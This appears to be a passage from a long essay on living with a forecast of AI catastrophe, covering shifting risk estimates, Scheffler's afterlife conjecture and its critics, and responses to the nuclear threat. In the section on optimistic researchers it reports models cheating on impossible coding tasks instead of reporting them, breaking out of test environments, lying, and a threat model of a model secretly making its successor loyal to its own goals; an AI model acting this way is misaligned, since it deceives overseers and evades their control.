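If all ten friends got the belief from the same essays, their agreement is little more evidence than one friend's opinion, and her estimate should be nearer 9.5% than 98%. If they would have said they believed it regardless of the evidence, to keep their jobs or their standing, their agreement is not evidence at all and she should return to 5%. Neither case gives her a reason to go below 5%. Learning that a group rewards a belief removes some of the support for it and is a good reason to examine the arguments directly, but it is not evidence that the belief is false.

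Patterns that look psychological can also have ordinary explanations. One of Valentine's readers found it suspicious that the people most afraid of advanced AI are also most afraid of not developing it. Another compared them to people in the Second World War who might have thought nuclear weapons both vital to build and terribly dangerous. Both fears follow from expecting the technology to be powerful.

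Believers can also reply that if distress doesn't show that a forecast is false, neither does the relief of giving it up. Wishful thinking is at least as common as morbid thinking, and plenty of people would rather not believe in a catastrophe. One LessWrong reader who expects one said they would much prefer a story about exploring new frontiers, and was "quite disappointed at reality" for not providing it. A fair re-examination has to be able to raise the estimate, as it did in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, up from 3.38% a year earlier.

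### Two researchers who became more optimistic

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, directed an AI safety program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad trace how Dalrymple reached this view. In 2012 he wasn't worried, because he thought advanced minds would naturally be drawn to good values. Then AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and he realized that a machine could develop strategic skill without any wisdom. Language models changed his mind again, because they absorb an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains them to pursue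 goals, and he thinks this has given them a good grasp of what goodness means. He believes current models are close enough to good values that further reflection and self-improvement will carry them the rest of the way, just as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. He still considers a risk of 5–8% unacceptable.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast episode from July 2026, reports that Dalrymple's P(doom) had fallen below 5%. But this figure excludes an outcome that many people would count as doom. Dalrymple thinks biological humans will inevitably lose power to AI over time, and he doesn't consider this necessarily bad. Someone who considers any permanent loss of human control a catastrophe could accept all his predictions and still have a P(doom) close to 100%.

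His reasons also raise the question that critics ask about pessimists. In Dalrymple and Alfour's *Dialogue* (2026), he says that talking to language models restored his confidence, and accepts that this should make some people very suspicious. Gabriel Alfour, who is much more worried about AI, warns him that people's minds adapt to whatever they spend time with. Alfour adds that the models regularly lie to him, which is hard to reconcile with their having understood goodness. Dalrymple replies that a calculus student can grasp a concept and still make mistakes in an exam. On the podcast he admitted that he couldn't "even transfer" his evidence. The conversations may have taught him something true, but other people can't check it, so they have little reason to change their minds because he did.

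Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the research organizations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In his essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he says he is fairly but not fully convinced that present methods will be enough. Models have mostly become better at doing what their developers intend, despite the classic fear that heavy training by reward would make them ruthless.

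Garriga-Alonso cites a test in which a model acting as a stock trader faced pressure to trade on inside information. The rate of misbehavior fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. He concludes that the model was trying to please its managers, not scheming against them. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He expects each aligned model to help supervise a slightly more capable successor, and developers to learn from failures as engineers do when a bridge falls. He adds that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger.

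A reader countered that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when it was told to report the problem instead. Garriga-Alonso also wrote before the summer of 2026, when models broke out of testing environments. Both facts weaken his claim that models behave well once they know what people want, though neither shows that models want to seize power.

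Evan Hubinger accepts that current models are quite well aligned, but he argues that a misaligned future model would not need to take over by itself. He thinks developers will probably use such a model to design its successor, which it could secretly make loyal to its own goals. The chain of supervision that Garriga-Alonso relies on would then pass misalignment from one model to the next. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* points out that much of people's trust in current models comes from the models being too weak to seize power if they tried. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

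The main point of disagreement is whether good behavior in weaker systems predicts good behavior in much stronger ones. Nobody can test this directly yet, so people who agree about every experiment so far can still have very different estimates of the risk. Other writers have lowered their estimates but are still worried. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* lowers its estimate because of how language models turned out, but guesses that only 10–20% of the work is done and that it is not on track to finish in time. *My AI vibes are shifting* describes a fall from 5% to 1%, and a reader asked how the listed reasons justified that drop. There seems to be no count of how many people have raised or lowered their estimates.

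### What happened to their sense of purpose

Neither Dalrymple nor Garriga-Alonso says much about whether he feels happier, but both found new work quickly. Garriga-Alonso wrote that worrying less about alignment left room for the world's biggest problems, and listed factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and the danger of one person ruling forever. He also listed the unsolved problem of how people will find meaning once AI does their work. "I don't want to be a housecat," he wrote. Dalrymple left his government program to pursue what he calls "Alignment with Awakening". He wants AI modeled on the bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure devoted to helping all beings, and hopes that people will one day see in their AI successors "ourselves fully realized".

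Both men still had a large problem to work on, so their experience may not carry over to someone whose friends, job and self-respect depend on expecting a catastrophe. One of Valentine's readers had spent years brooding over AI strategy as a form of escape. They would have been afraid to stop, because much of their sense of social security came from being the sort of person who did it. Arguing with themselves seldom helped, but they found it easier to stop after becoming more secure in other parts of their life. They said stopping was an important step toward making real progress on the problem.

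## Whether present lives need a human future to have meaning

Someone who re-examines the forecast and still believes it may wonder whether what she does now matters less if humanity will end soon. In *The Afterlife*, two lectures given at Berkeley, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that much of it would matter less. The book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) includes a revised version and replies from four other philosophers. By "afterlife" Scheffler means only that other people go on living after one's own death. He doesn't believe in a personal afterlife, and he writes mainly about people who don't either.

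### The doomsday and infertility scenarios

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler predicts that most people would feel profound dismay at this prospect. Few would be indifferent on the grounds that they would already be dead, and few would add up the joy and suffering the asteroid would prevent to decide whether it was good on balance. He concludes that people care about more than their own experiences and the best overall result, and that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.

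Much of the dismay would be about loved ones, who would die suddenly and often young. To set this aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still reach old age, but no one will come after them. People become listless and depressed, and even lose interest in sex. Theo, the narrator and an Oxford academic, tries to enjoy books, wine and nature but seldom manages it.

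Scheffler's central prediction, which he calls the afterlife conjecture, is that if humanity became infertile, people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to do them and stop caring about them. He thinks this would happen even if robots looked after the last generation in old age, and even if its members had always known they were the last.

The novel only weakly supports the prediction, as Scheffler more or less admits. The Philosophers' Magazine's *If there is no afterlife, does anything matter?* points out that Theo was already bored and numb before the infertility began. He recovers because he falls in love, not because he regains faith in humanity's future.

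### From what people would feel to what matters

A prediction about feelings doesn't show that the activities would be worth less. Scheffler partly addresses this problem with another thought experiment. Suppose people in the infertile world could regain their enthusiasm by taking a drug that made them believe, falsely, that humanity would continue. He expects that, before taking it, they would consider the drug a much worse remedy than an actual return of fertility, because it would only make their activities *seem* to matter. If so, people already assume that the value of what they do depends on humanity really having a future, not just on their believing it has one.

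Scheffler acknowledges that people could be wrong to assume their work would lose its value if humanity had no future. He finds such a mistake implausible for cancer research, which would lose the future patients it was meant to help. He is less sure about scholarship. A historian who gave up a study of Bulgarian military history might be making an error, or might have discovered that its value had always depended on its place in a continuing human story.

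This limits what someone who expects an AI catastrophe can learn from the conjecture. If her work has started to feel pointless, the conjecture implies that many people in her position would feel the same. Whether her work is actually pointless depends on the kind of work it is.

Scheffler finds it surprising that people cheerfully pursue goals they won't live to see, not that they would give up on a cure that can't arrive in time. A sixty-year-old researcher keeps working on cancer even though she knows she will probably die before anyone cures it. She might stop if she learned that everyone else would die shortly after her. Scheffler argues that, in this respect, the survival of strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

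### Which activities would lose their point

Scheffler sorts activities roughly as follows, and says that individuals would differ.

| Activity | What he expects | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer research, earthquake safety, much political reform | would lose much of its point | success may be far off, or most of the benefit goes to later generations |
| Keeping up a tradition, or helping a nation or community flourish | would lose much of its point | the tradition or group would soon end anyway |
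| Having children | far fewer people would want to | in the doomsday scenario, the children die within thirty days of the parent |
| Art and scholarship | uncertain | they often depend on an imagined future audience |
| Music, nature, good food, sex | might become less rewarding | people may see a good life as one link in a chain of generations |
| Friendship | would still matter, perhaps more | friends are a comfort, though they also need outside interests to share |
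| Relief from severe pain | would matter as much as ever | it has nothing to do with later generations |
| Winning a game | would matter as much as ever to the players | it never mattered outside the game |

Scheffler calls games "self-contained bubbles of significance". A hotel on a Monopoly board matters to a player who knows that it has no importance outside the game. But people may enjoy games as a rest from serious things, so they might stop enjoying them if few serious things were left.

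Humanity's survival would also still matter. People in the infertile world are distressed because they care whether humanity goes on, even though they know it won't.

### Wolf's and Frankfurt's replies

Susan Wolf accepts that people's expectation of a human future greatly shapes how they think about their activities, but she doubts that losing it should make them lose heart. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the news of coming extinction would be disorienting at first, but that people would have no good reason not to "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". She expects their lives to be meaningful, though not necessarily happy.

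Scheffler and Wolf disagree partly over Alvy Singer, a character in the film *Annie Hall* who, at nine, refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks that this is funny because the end is billions of years away, and that Alvy might have a point if it were due soon after his own death. Wolf argues instead that if extinction in the distant future doesn't make homework pointless, extinction in eighty years shouldn't either, since Alvy would have just as long to use what he learns.

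In the lectures, Scheffler can explain the difference between a distant end and a near one only by suggesting that people don't know how to think about billions of years, and he isn't sure this is a reason. This explanation is weak for homework, but he has a better one for cancer research. An end in a billion years leaves plenty of time to find a cure and treat patients, while an end in eighty years may not. Wolf's argument therefore works for activities whose benefits arrive within a lifetime.

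Harry Frankfurt objects that people value many things at least partly for their own sake. *How the Afterlife Matters*, Oxford University Press' set of study questions on his reply, gives music, friendship and creative activity as examples. Frankfurt thinks painting a marvelous picture could satisfy an artist enormously, even if nobody would be left to admire it a month after the artist's death. Scientists might even enjoy searching for a cure that would come too late. He suspects people would react to the end of humanity in very different ways, which casts doubt on any prediction about what "we" would feel.

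Roman Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, answers that a person can value a thing without valuing the work of making it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after his death, before anyone can find it. Frankfurt might still find philosophy interesting, but he might not bother to write it down, because creative work is hard and people do it partly for an audience. Frankfurt could reply that living people are audience enough, and that the island example removes them along with future generations. Altshuler suggests that creators need approval that lasts, because otherwise they can't tell good work from a passing fad. This may be true of an ambitious novelist, but it hardly applies to someone who sings in a choir.

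An example in Travis Timmerman's *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* supports Frankfurt. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much, so it is hard to see why carving it is now less worthwhile. Scheffler could say that Alice belongs to a tradition of sculpture that will now die out. Timmerman grants that reasonable people may disagree, but the value of her work seems to depend little on a tradition she had no plans to influence.

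Scheffler can accept much of this. He already thinks friendship would survive, he leaves the fate of the arts open, and his conjecture is about many activities rather than all of them. But if Wolf and Frankfurt are right about the activities in the middle of the table, a person who loses those at the top still has plenty to do. Timmerman thinks most people's projects mainly serve people who are already alive, and that those who lose a project aimed at the future could replace it with something equally meaningful.

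Timmerman also thinks it could be appropriate to lament the end of humanity even if it left nobody's life worse overall. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, offers a different reason to care about it, which is that people are attached to humanity whether or not they contribute to its future. A nurse whose patients need her this week may therefore dread extinction without misjudging the value of nursing.

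### Trisel on achievements that nothing can undo

Eight years before Scheffler's lectures, Brooke Alan Trisel's *Human extinction and the value of our efforts* (2004) disputed the claim that human efforts are pointless if humanity will end. Trisel argued that the significance of what people do doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. Someone who thinks it does may be judging her life by the unreasonable standard that only permanent effects count.

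Trisel also distinguishes things from events. Buildings and paintings will decay once nobody is left to look after them. But an achievement is an event, and nothing can change the fact that it happened. A teacher who taught a child to read will always have done so. Trisel admits that the same is true of wrongs.

Trisel's argument is a good answer to someone who fears that extinction would cancel what she has already done, and it extends Sabien's point about the Afghan girls who went to school before the Taliban returned. It helps less with unfinished work. A researcher who never found the cure she was seeking can look back on years of skillful effort, but she did not achieve her goal. The argument therefore favors activities that people complete as they go, such as teaching a lesson or playing a concert.

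### What experiments have found

No published experiment appears to have described Scheffler's scenarios to a broad sample and asked which activities people would still find worthwhile. A simple version could tell half the participants that humanity will end thirty days after their death, tell the others that it will last another 10,000 years, and compare how the two groups rate the same activities. People might predict their own reactions badly, a problem Scheffler acknowledges in his thought experiments. Existing studies test parts of his conjecture or similar claims.

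*I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) used records of 270 million player actions in the online game ArcheAge to study what people do when a world is about to end. The developers deleted all the players' data at the end of a test period, so progress in the last few days counted for nothing. Near the end, players largely stopped advancing their characters and completed far fewer quests. There was no general breakdown in behavior, although a few unusual players became more likely to kill others.

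This is roughly the pattern Scheffler predicts for projects with long-term goals, though without the widespread despair he also predicts. But the players had lives to return to when the game world disappeared. The game was also a bubble of significance in Scheffler's sense, so the study is weak evidence of how people would treat their real work or families.

In *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested how bad people think extinction is. One of the team explains in Practical Ethics' *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) that participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. A large majority thought the difference between the first two was greater than that between the second and third, so most did not see the loss of all future generations as the worst part of extinction.

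This seems to count against Scheffler, who thinks the existence of future people matters enormously to us. But more participants found extinction uniquely bad when the scenario involved less direct harm, when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, or when extinction meant losing a utopian future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly focus on immediate death and suffering. That supports Scheffler's decision to use an infertility scenario, which removes most of the direct harm. However, the participants were judging how bad an event would be, and someone can think extinction uniquely terrible without finding her own work any less worthwhile.

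In five studies from 2015, Uri Lifshin and his colleagues expected a scientific article predicting the end of the world to be more threatening to people who don't believe in a soul. PsyPost reports that believers in an immortal soul were more accepting of such scenarios. This fits Scheffler's suggestion that a person may need to believe that either she or other people will live on after her death in order to live a life full of things that matter. But people can accept that the world will end without finding life meaningful in the meantime, and religious people may already have expected an end for other reasons.

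### When the end is probable but not certain

Scheffler's scenarios make extinction certain, while most people who expect an AI catastrophe think that humanity has some chance. Uncertainty usually weakens the threat to meaning. Suppose that a share *a* of an activity's value doesn't depend on later generations, and that the rest counts only if humanity survives, which has probability *p*. The activity's expected value, as a fraction of what it would be if survival were certain, is then

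*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

A medical researcher might get a tenth of the value of her work from solving puzzles and being with colleagues, and the rest from future cures. If humanity has a 90% chance of survival, her work keeps 91% of its expected value. At 50% it keeps 55%, and at 5% about 15%. For an amateur violinist with the shares reversed, the figures are 99%, 95% and about 91%. The shares are invented, but they show that a person's P(doom) affects the expected value of some activities much less than others.

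Researchers are also used to working on projects that will probably fail. If a project has a 10% chance of success, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving to benefit from it, the chance of both is 5%. People sometimes work for years on projects with worse prospects. If humanity does survive, a successful project will be worth just as much as if there had never been any danger.

How unsettled people feel may not be proportional to the risk they expect. Scheffler thinks that people normally take humanity's future for granted, and a modest risk could be enough to stop them doing so, though he doesn't say how large it would have to be. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might then feel almost as unsettled as someone who puts it at 90%. But The Argument's poll of voters suggests that believing in some risk doesn't reliably have this effect.

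### When one would die in it too

In both of Scheffler's scenarios, you reach old age. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years expects to die too, along with her children and friends. She faces both an early death and the end of humanity, which philosophers and doctors usually consider separately.

| | Humanity continues | Humanity ends |
|---|---|---|
| **You live a normal lifespan** | ordinary life | Scheffler's scenarios |
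| **You die within ten years** | terminal illness | extinction from AI |

Altshuler thinks Scheffler neglects the difference between dying eventually and dying soon. Scheffler contrasts how happily people carry on, knowing they will die, with how they would react to humanity's *imminent* end. But learning that one will die soon also upsets many plans. People choose projects to suit the lifespan they expect, so knowing they will die at the end of it doesn't disrupt those projects.

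The prospect of an early death strengthens the threat to meaning, because it also rules out things that Scheffler's scenarios leave possible, such as finishing a long apprenticeship or growing old with a partner. It also makes it harder to tell whether a person is distressed about humanity's future or her own. She can ask herself how she would feel if a doctor gave her ten years to live and humanity were safe. If she would be just as upset, her distress is mostly about dying early, and many people have found ways to live well with that prospect.

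Dying people often take comfort in what will continue without them, as Hal Finney did in his legacy. Scheffler compares a future that contains one's friends and family to a party one had to leave early. Extinction would remove this comfort, so in that respect it is worse than a terminal illness.

In another respect, a sudden catastrophe is easier to live with than infertility. People could rely on a functioning society until close to the end, instead of spending decades among empty schools and closing hospitals.

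The other form of AI catastrophe, in which humans survive but permanently lose control, may cause little of the loss of meaning that Scheffler describes. People would still live after us, so a cure for cancer could still help them. Political reform would lose more of its meaning, because later generations might have no say in how they lived.

AI systems might also outlast humans. Scheffler writes in a note that nonhuman persons could be some consolation for our extinction, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected to ours. According to the reading notes *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher who replied to him, would find extinction less troubling if a later species appreciated what humans had valued and why. This could comfort Dalrymple, who hopes people will see themselves in their AI successors, but not someone who expects an AI indifferent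 to everything humans value.

### Research, children, friendship and music

Research whose benefits are decades away loses the most value. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% per decade, there is only a 12.5% chance that anyone will be left to use a treatment that is thirty years away. A medical researcher with that forecast has a good reason to prefer a project that could help patients in five years. A mathematician loses less, because once she has proved and understood a theorem, she already has part of what she wanted.

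Raising a child involves both preparing them for adulthood and caring for them now. The forecast threatens the first part. A parent who saves for university or insists on an hour of piano practice is acting for the sake of an adult the child may never become. But a frightened four-year-old needs comfort tonight whatever happens in ten years. Wolf's point about helping each other applies most strongly here. Children also give many parents a connection with the future, which Scheffler thinks people badly want, and the forecast damages that connection even when the daily care goes well. His prediction that few people would have children in a doomed world can't guide someone who already has them.

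Friendship passes all three philosophers' tests. Two friends who expect to die in ten years can still be friends for that time. The main danger, which Scheffler mentions, is that friends need interests outside the friendship and may lose them. If both lose faith in everything else, they may end up talking only about AI, so they have a reason to keep up a shared hobby even when it seems trivial.

How much a musician loses by expecting a catastrophe depends on what she wants from music. According to an essay in The Point, nobody would take up the violin hours before dying. Similarly, a beginner who hopes to play well in fifteen years has less reason to start if she expects a catastrophe in ten. Someone who already plays in a quartet on Thursdays loses almost nothing. A composer who writes for posterity loses a good deal, but one who writes for next month's concert is in the same position as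 Alice with her ice sculpture, because she won't outlive her audience if they all die in the same catastrophe.

### Trying to prevent the end

Scheffler's last generation can do nothing about its situation, but some people think they can make an AI catastrophe less likely. For them, the danger threatens some sources of meaning but adds another, the work of preventing it. People care about humanity's survival even when they doubt it will happen, so this work still has a point as the forecast gets worse, unless the chance of making a difference falls to almost nothing. A small chance may not be enough to sustain hope, however.

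The Point's essay compares the last generation with the passengers of Flight 93, who fought their hijackers in September 2001. It argues that the passengers had an easier task because they could still act for the sake of people who would outlive them. Someone working to prevent an AI catastrophe is more like the passengers, even if she thinks she will probably fail.

Scheffler thinks work to protect humanity's survival is usually described too narrowly, as a duty to future generations. He argues that people alive now also depend on those generations, because much of what they do would lose its point if no one came after them. On this view, a cancer researcher who supports a treaty on superintelligence is protecting the value of her own research as well as her grandchildren. Scheffler calls it a stroke of good fortune that humanity's survival is partly under our control, since our own survival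 after death isn't.

Preventing the catastrophe is a more fragile purpose than friendship or music, because its value is almost entirely in the result. If the catastrophe comes anyway, Trisel can say that the attempt will always have happened, but the campaigner wanted much more than that. She would therefore be mistaken to treat prevention as the only thing worth doing. Scheffler's argument doesn't support that view, since survival is valuable partly because it lets other activities matter. If she gives up her friends and her quartet for the cause, she loses the parts of her life that would have been worthwhile even if the cause failed.

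Expecting the end does not always make people want to prevent it. In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Petrova (2026) describes research in which people's beliefs about how the world will end predicted whether they wanted to prevent or ignore threats such as climate change and AI. Scheffler similarly worried that belief in a personal afterlife could reconcile people too easily to the disappearance of life on Earth.

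## How people lived with the threat of nuclear war

Since the late 1940s, people have lived with weapons that could kill them and everyone they love within hours. The nuclear threat is the closest precedent for living with the prospect of an AI catastrophe, because humans created the danger and expected it to strike suddenly. Writers disagreed about whether people should think about the bomb more or less, and psychologists tried for decades to measure how frightened people were and what they did about it.

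### Carrying on as before

In *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948), the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis urged people to think about the bomb less. He told them to live as they would have in the sixteenth century, when plague reached London almost every year, or as they already did with cancer and road accidents. Even before scientists invented the bomb, he argued, everyone was going to die, many of them painfully, and the bomb only added one more way. If it came, he wanted people to be working, listening to music, bathing the children or playing darts. He accepted that bombs might break their bodies but said bombs did not have to dominate their minds.

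This is sound advice about attention. A father who thinks about missiles while bathing his son enjoys the bath less and makes nobody safer. The argument that everyone was going to die anyway is weaker, because people still have good reason to care whether they die at thirty or at eighty. The comparison with plague also fit better in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, than it did once two countries had thousands of far more powerful ones.

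Lewis expected readers to reply that the bomb could end civilization. He answered that civilization would end anyway, because the Earth will someday become uninhabitable and the stars will burn out. He wrote that passengers who know their ship is bound to sink will be calmer on hearing that its boiler might explode than those who imagined they were going somewhere. One forum reader objected that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner matters. The objection seems right, since a great many people could live good lives in the extra time. Scheffler faced the same difficulty in discussing Alvy Singer's homework.

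People who recommend the essay to readers worried about AI tend to prefer its opening. The extract that Scammell and DivineMango reproduce from the Solstice reading stops well before Lewis turns to religion, which he thought held the real answer. In his view, anyone who believes that nature is all there is can choose only between suicide, pleasure and defying the universe by living according to human values. He admired defiance most but thought it incoherent, because those values would themselves be accidents of nature. A nonbeliever can answer that love for a child may have an accidental origin and still be a good reason to bathe the child tonight. The practical advice therefore works without the theology, though Lewis's own calm may have depended on it, because he didn't believe that death was the end.

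Lewis also believed that humanity's survival is worth having only if it is achieved by honorable and merciful means, and that nothing is more likely to destroy a species than a determination to survive at all costs. Yudkowsky has a similar rule against breaking ordinary ethics out of desperation, though he justifies it by its consequences.

### Feeling the danger

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought people weren't nearly frightened enough. In essays from the 1950s and early 1960s, he argued that humans had learned to make things whose effects they couldn't imagine. A person can mourn one death and perhaps picture ten, but a hundred thousand is only a number, so decent people could help prepare a massacre without feeling they were doing anything terrible. Anders told readers to deliberately stretch their imaginations until they could feel the scale of what their technology could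 do. He wanted them to have the courage to be afraid, mainly on behalf of others, and hoped the fear would drive them into the streets instead of into shelters. He also believed the danger was permanent, because nobody can unlearn how to build a bomb.

Lewis worried about people who were too frightened to get on with their lives, while Anders worried about people who bathe their children, play darts and never ask what their government is doing.

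Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, tried to explain why people felt so little about the threat of nuclear war. In 1962 he interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, many of whom recalled that they saw the dead and dying clearly but quickly stopped feeling anything. He called this psychic numbing, and thought it had kept the horror from overwhelming them. He later applied the term to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion but knew what the weapons could do and went about their lives unmoved.

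This wider use is much harder to defend. An accountant in Ohio who seldom thinks about missiles may be numb, but he may also be busy or have decided that he can't do anything about them. Robert Coles, a child psychiatrist at Harvard, complained that the theory treated calm people as if they had fallen back on primitive defenses, according to an opinion article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson (1984). If both fear and calm confirm the theory, nothing could count against it. Valentine's post about AI has the same weakness, except that it treats fear rather than calm as the cover for something else.

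Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism and antinuclear campaigner, developed a practical response in workshops from the late 1970s onward. She thought people suppressed their despair because they were afraid of falling apart or seeming weak, and that suppressing it used up energy they could have spent on action. Her workshops went roughly in this order:

1. Participants said aloud what they feared and grieved for, while the others listened without trying to cheer them up.
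2. Macy encouraged them to see their pain as evidence of how much they cared about other people.
3. They decided on something to do, often with the others in the room.

Duleba's steps for grieving over AI begin much like Macy's method but don't have to end in action. Most of the evidence for Macy's method is what participants reported afterwards. No controlled trial appears to have compared her workshops with an alternative such as an ordinary discussion group, so it is hard to tell how much the grieving helped beyond being with other people and making a plan.

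Some campaigners came to doubt that frightening people helped. *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) argued that activists' "bombing run" tactics had numbed many of the people they were trying to rouse. It recommended appealing to anger, love and hope, and giving people something to do. This is consistent with Lifton's view that the nuclear threat numbs people, but conflicts with Anders's view that people should be made more afraid.

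### What surveys of children found

In *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat*, Sibylle Escalona (1964) reported on 311 children aged 10 to 17 in the New York area. Without mentioning war, she and her colleagues asked them how the world might be different in ten years and how they would like it to be different. One child answered, "We be dead." The children wrote about robots, flying cars and trips to the moon, but 70% also brought up war or peace.

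The proportion of children who mentioned war rose steeply with social class, from 39% in most of the poor groups to 100% among upper-middle-class children, though poor children who mentioned it were at least as pessimistic as the rest. Escalona thought many poor children had less "room" for remote dangers because they were worried about gangs, money and school grades. The team used four versions of the questionnaire and collected some of the answers in October and November 1962, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. Escalona warned that nobody could generalize from the results, even to New York City. She was nevertheless convinced that uncertainty about the future was damaging children's development, partly because they saw adults evading the danger or despairing over it, but her data didn't test this hypothesis.

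Milton Schwebel surveyed children after the Berlin crisis of 1961 and also found that many expected a nuclear war. Researchers then lost interest until the late 1970s, when the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to 1,143 high school students in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore. About 40% had become aware of the nuclear threat by the age of 12, and most were concerned about some aspect of it. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reviews this survey alongside better ones.

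| Survey | When | Who answered | How the subject came up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalona | 1962–63 | 311 New York children | open questions about the future | 70% mentioned war or peace |
| Jerald Bachman and colleagues | 1976–82 | over 16,000 American high school seniors a year | a list of national problems | boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% to 31% |
| Beardslee and Mack | 1978–80 | 1,143 students in three American cities | a questionnaire about nuclear matters only | most were concerned |
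| John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor | 1983 | 913 Californians aged 11–19 | one of 20 possible worries | 58% worried or very worried |
| Daniel Offer and colleagues | 1983–84 | 356 students in the Chicago area | a general question about world problems | about 20% raised nuclear war or energy |
| Tytti Solantaus and colleagues | early 1980s | 6,851 Finns aged 12–18 | a request to name three main fears | 81% named war |

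The early findings were weak because of the questions researchers asked and the students they sampled. Beardslee and Mack's questions included "What does the word nuclear bring to mind?" and one about what effects the threat of nuclear war had had on the student. Students could tell from these questions what the researchers cared about, and the second presupposed that there had been an effect. Beardslee and Mack also used schools they could get into rather than a representative sample, and didn't ask how nuclear war compared with other worries. Beardslee acknowledges all of this and calls the results preliminary.

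Other surveys had worse problems. The Harvard Crimson reports that in 1982 thousands of students filled in similar questionnaires during a "Day of Dialogue" that Educators for Social Responsibility had devoted to the subject. Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* attacks a school curriculum that began by handing children a picture of a mushroom cloud and asking what it meant to them. A survey of that class might mostly have measured the effect of the lesson. Many of the psychiatrists also supported a freeze on nuclear weapons and hoped that frightened children would win people over to it. That gave them little reason to look for children who weren't worried, though it doesn't make their numbers false.

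Goldenring and Doctor avoided leading questions by hiding nuclear war among 19 other worries. It came third, behind a parent's death and bad grades. When the students chose their five greatest worries, it ranked second. Bachman's surveys addressed the sampling problem by covering about 130 schools across 48 states. In 1982, just over a third of seniors agreed or mostly agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation" would probably be humanity's fate within their lifetimes. If they meant it, they were more pessimistic about that threat than most AI researchers are about AI. But most seniors that year also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

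Studies with better methods still disagreed. Only a fifth of students in Chicago mentioned nuclear issues when asked a general question about the world's problems, while four fifths of young Finns named war as a main fear in a postal survey about health. The Finnish figure covers war of any kind, and Finland's long border with the Soviet Union may have raised it. It is safe to conclude that a large minority of young people, and in some places a majority, were seriously worried.

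Much less is known about how the worry affected them. In a 1984 Gallup survey of 514 American teenagers, 49% said that the possibility of nuclear war had influenced their plans. In Toronto, 24% of students reported at least some desire to live only for today. In interviews with 31 Boston teenagers, a few said that they had decided not to have children. Beardslee found no studies of whether such feelings changed behavior, although Slemrod tried to find out whether they affected how much adults saved.

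### Coles's dissent

In the summer of 1984, Coles told scientists at Los Alamos, where their predecessors had built the first atomic bombs, that his colleagues had exaggerated children's terror. He had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each and another 200 about five times each. He found real fear of the bomb among some well-off children. But Black children in the Boston neighborhood of Roxbury talked about drugs, drink and a future without work, and Pueblo children in New Mexico were more skeptical of the "Anglo World" than interested in its weapons. He thought a questionnaire couldn't show how much a worry mattered in a child's life.

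Beardslee replied that Coles hadn't explained how he chose the children or which interviews to report. Beardslee had helped run the surveys that Coles was criticizing, but his best evidence came from Bachman. In 1982, 46% of Black high school seniors expected annihilation within their lifetimes, compared with 34% of white seniors, and seniors not planning to go to college were more pessimistic than those who were. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that only privileged children were concerned.

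Both men may have been describing something real. A teenager in Roxbury could agree in a survey that the world would probably end and still spend his evenings worrying about his brother's drug habit. The surveys recorded what children believed, while Coles listened for what occupied their minds. The Argument's poll found a similar gap in adults' views on AI.

### Adults who expected a war and did nothing

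In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske drew on more than 50 studies, mostly of adults. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. By the 1980s about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Yet the typical adult seldom worried about nuclear war. About 77% supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides, but most never wrote a letter, signed a petition or gave money to a campaign.

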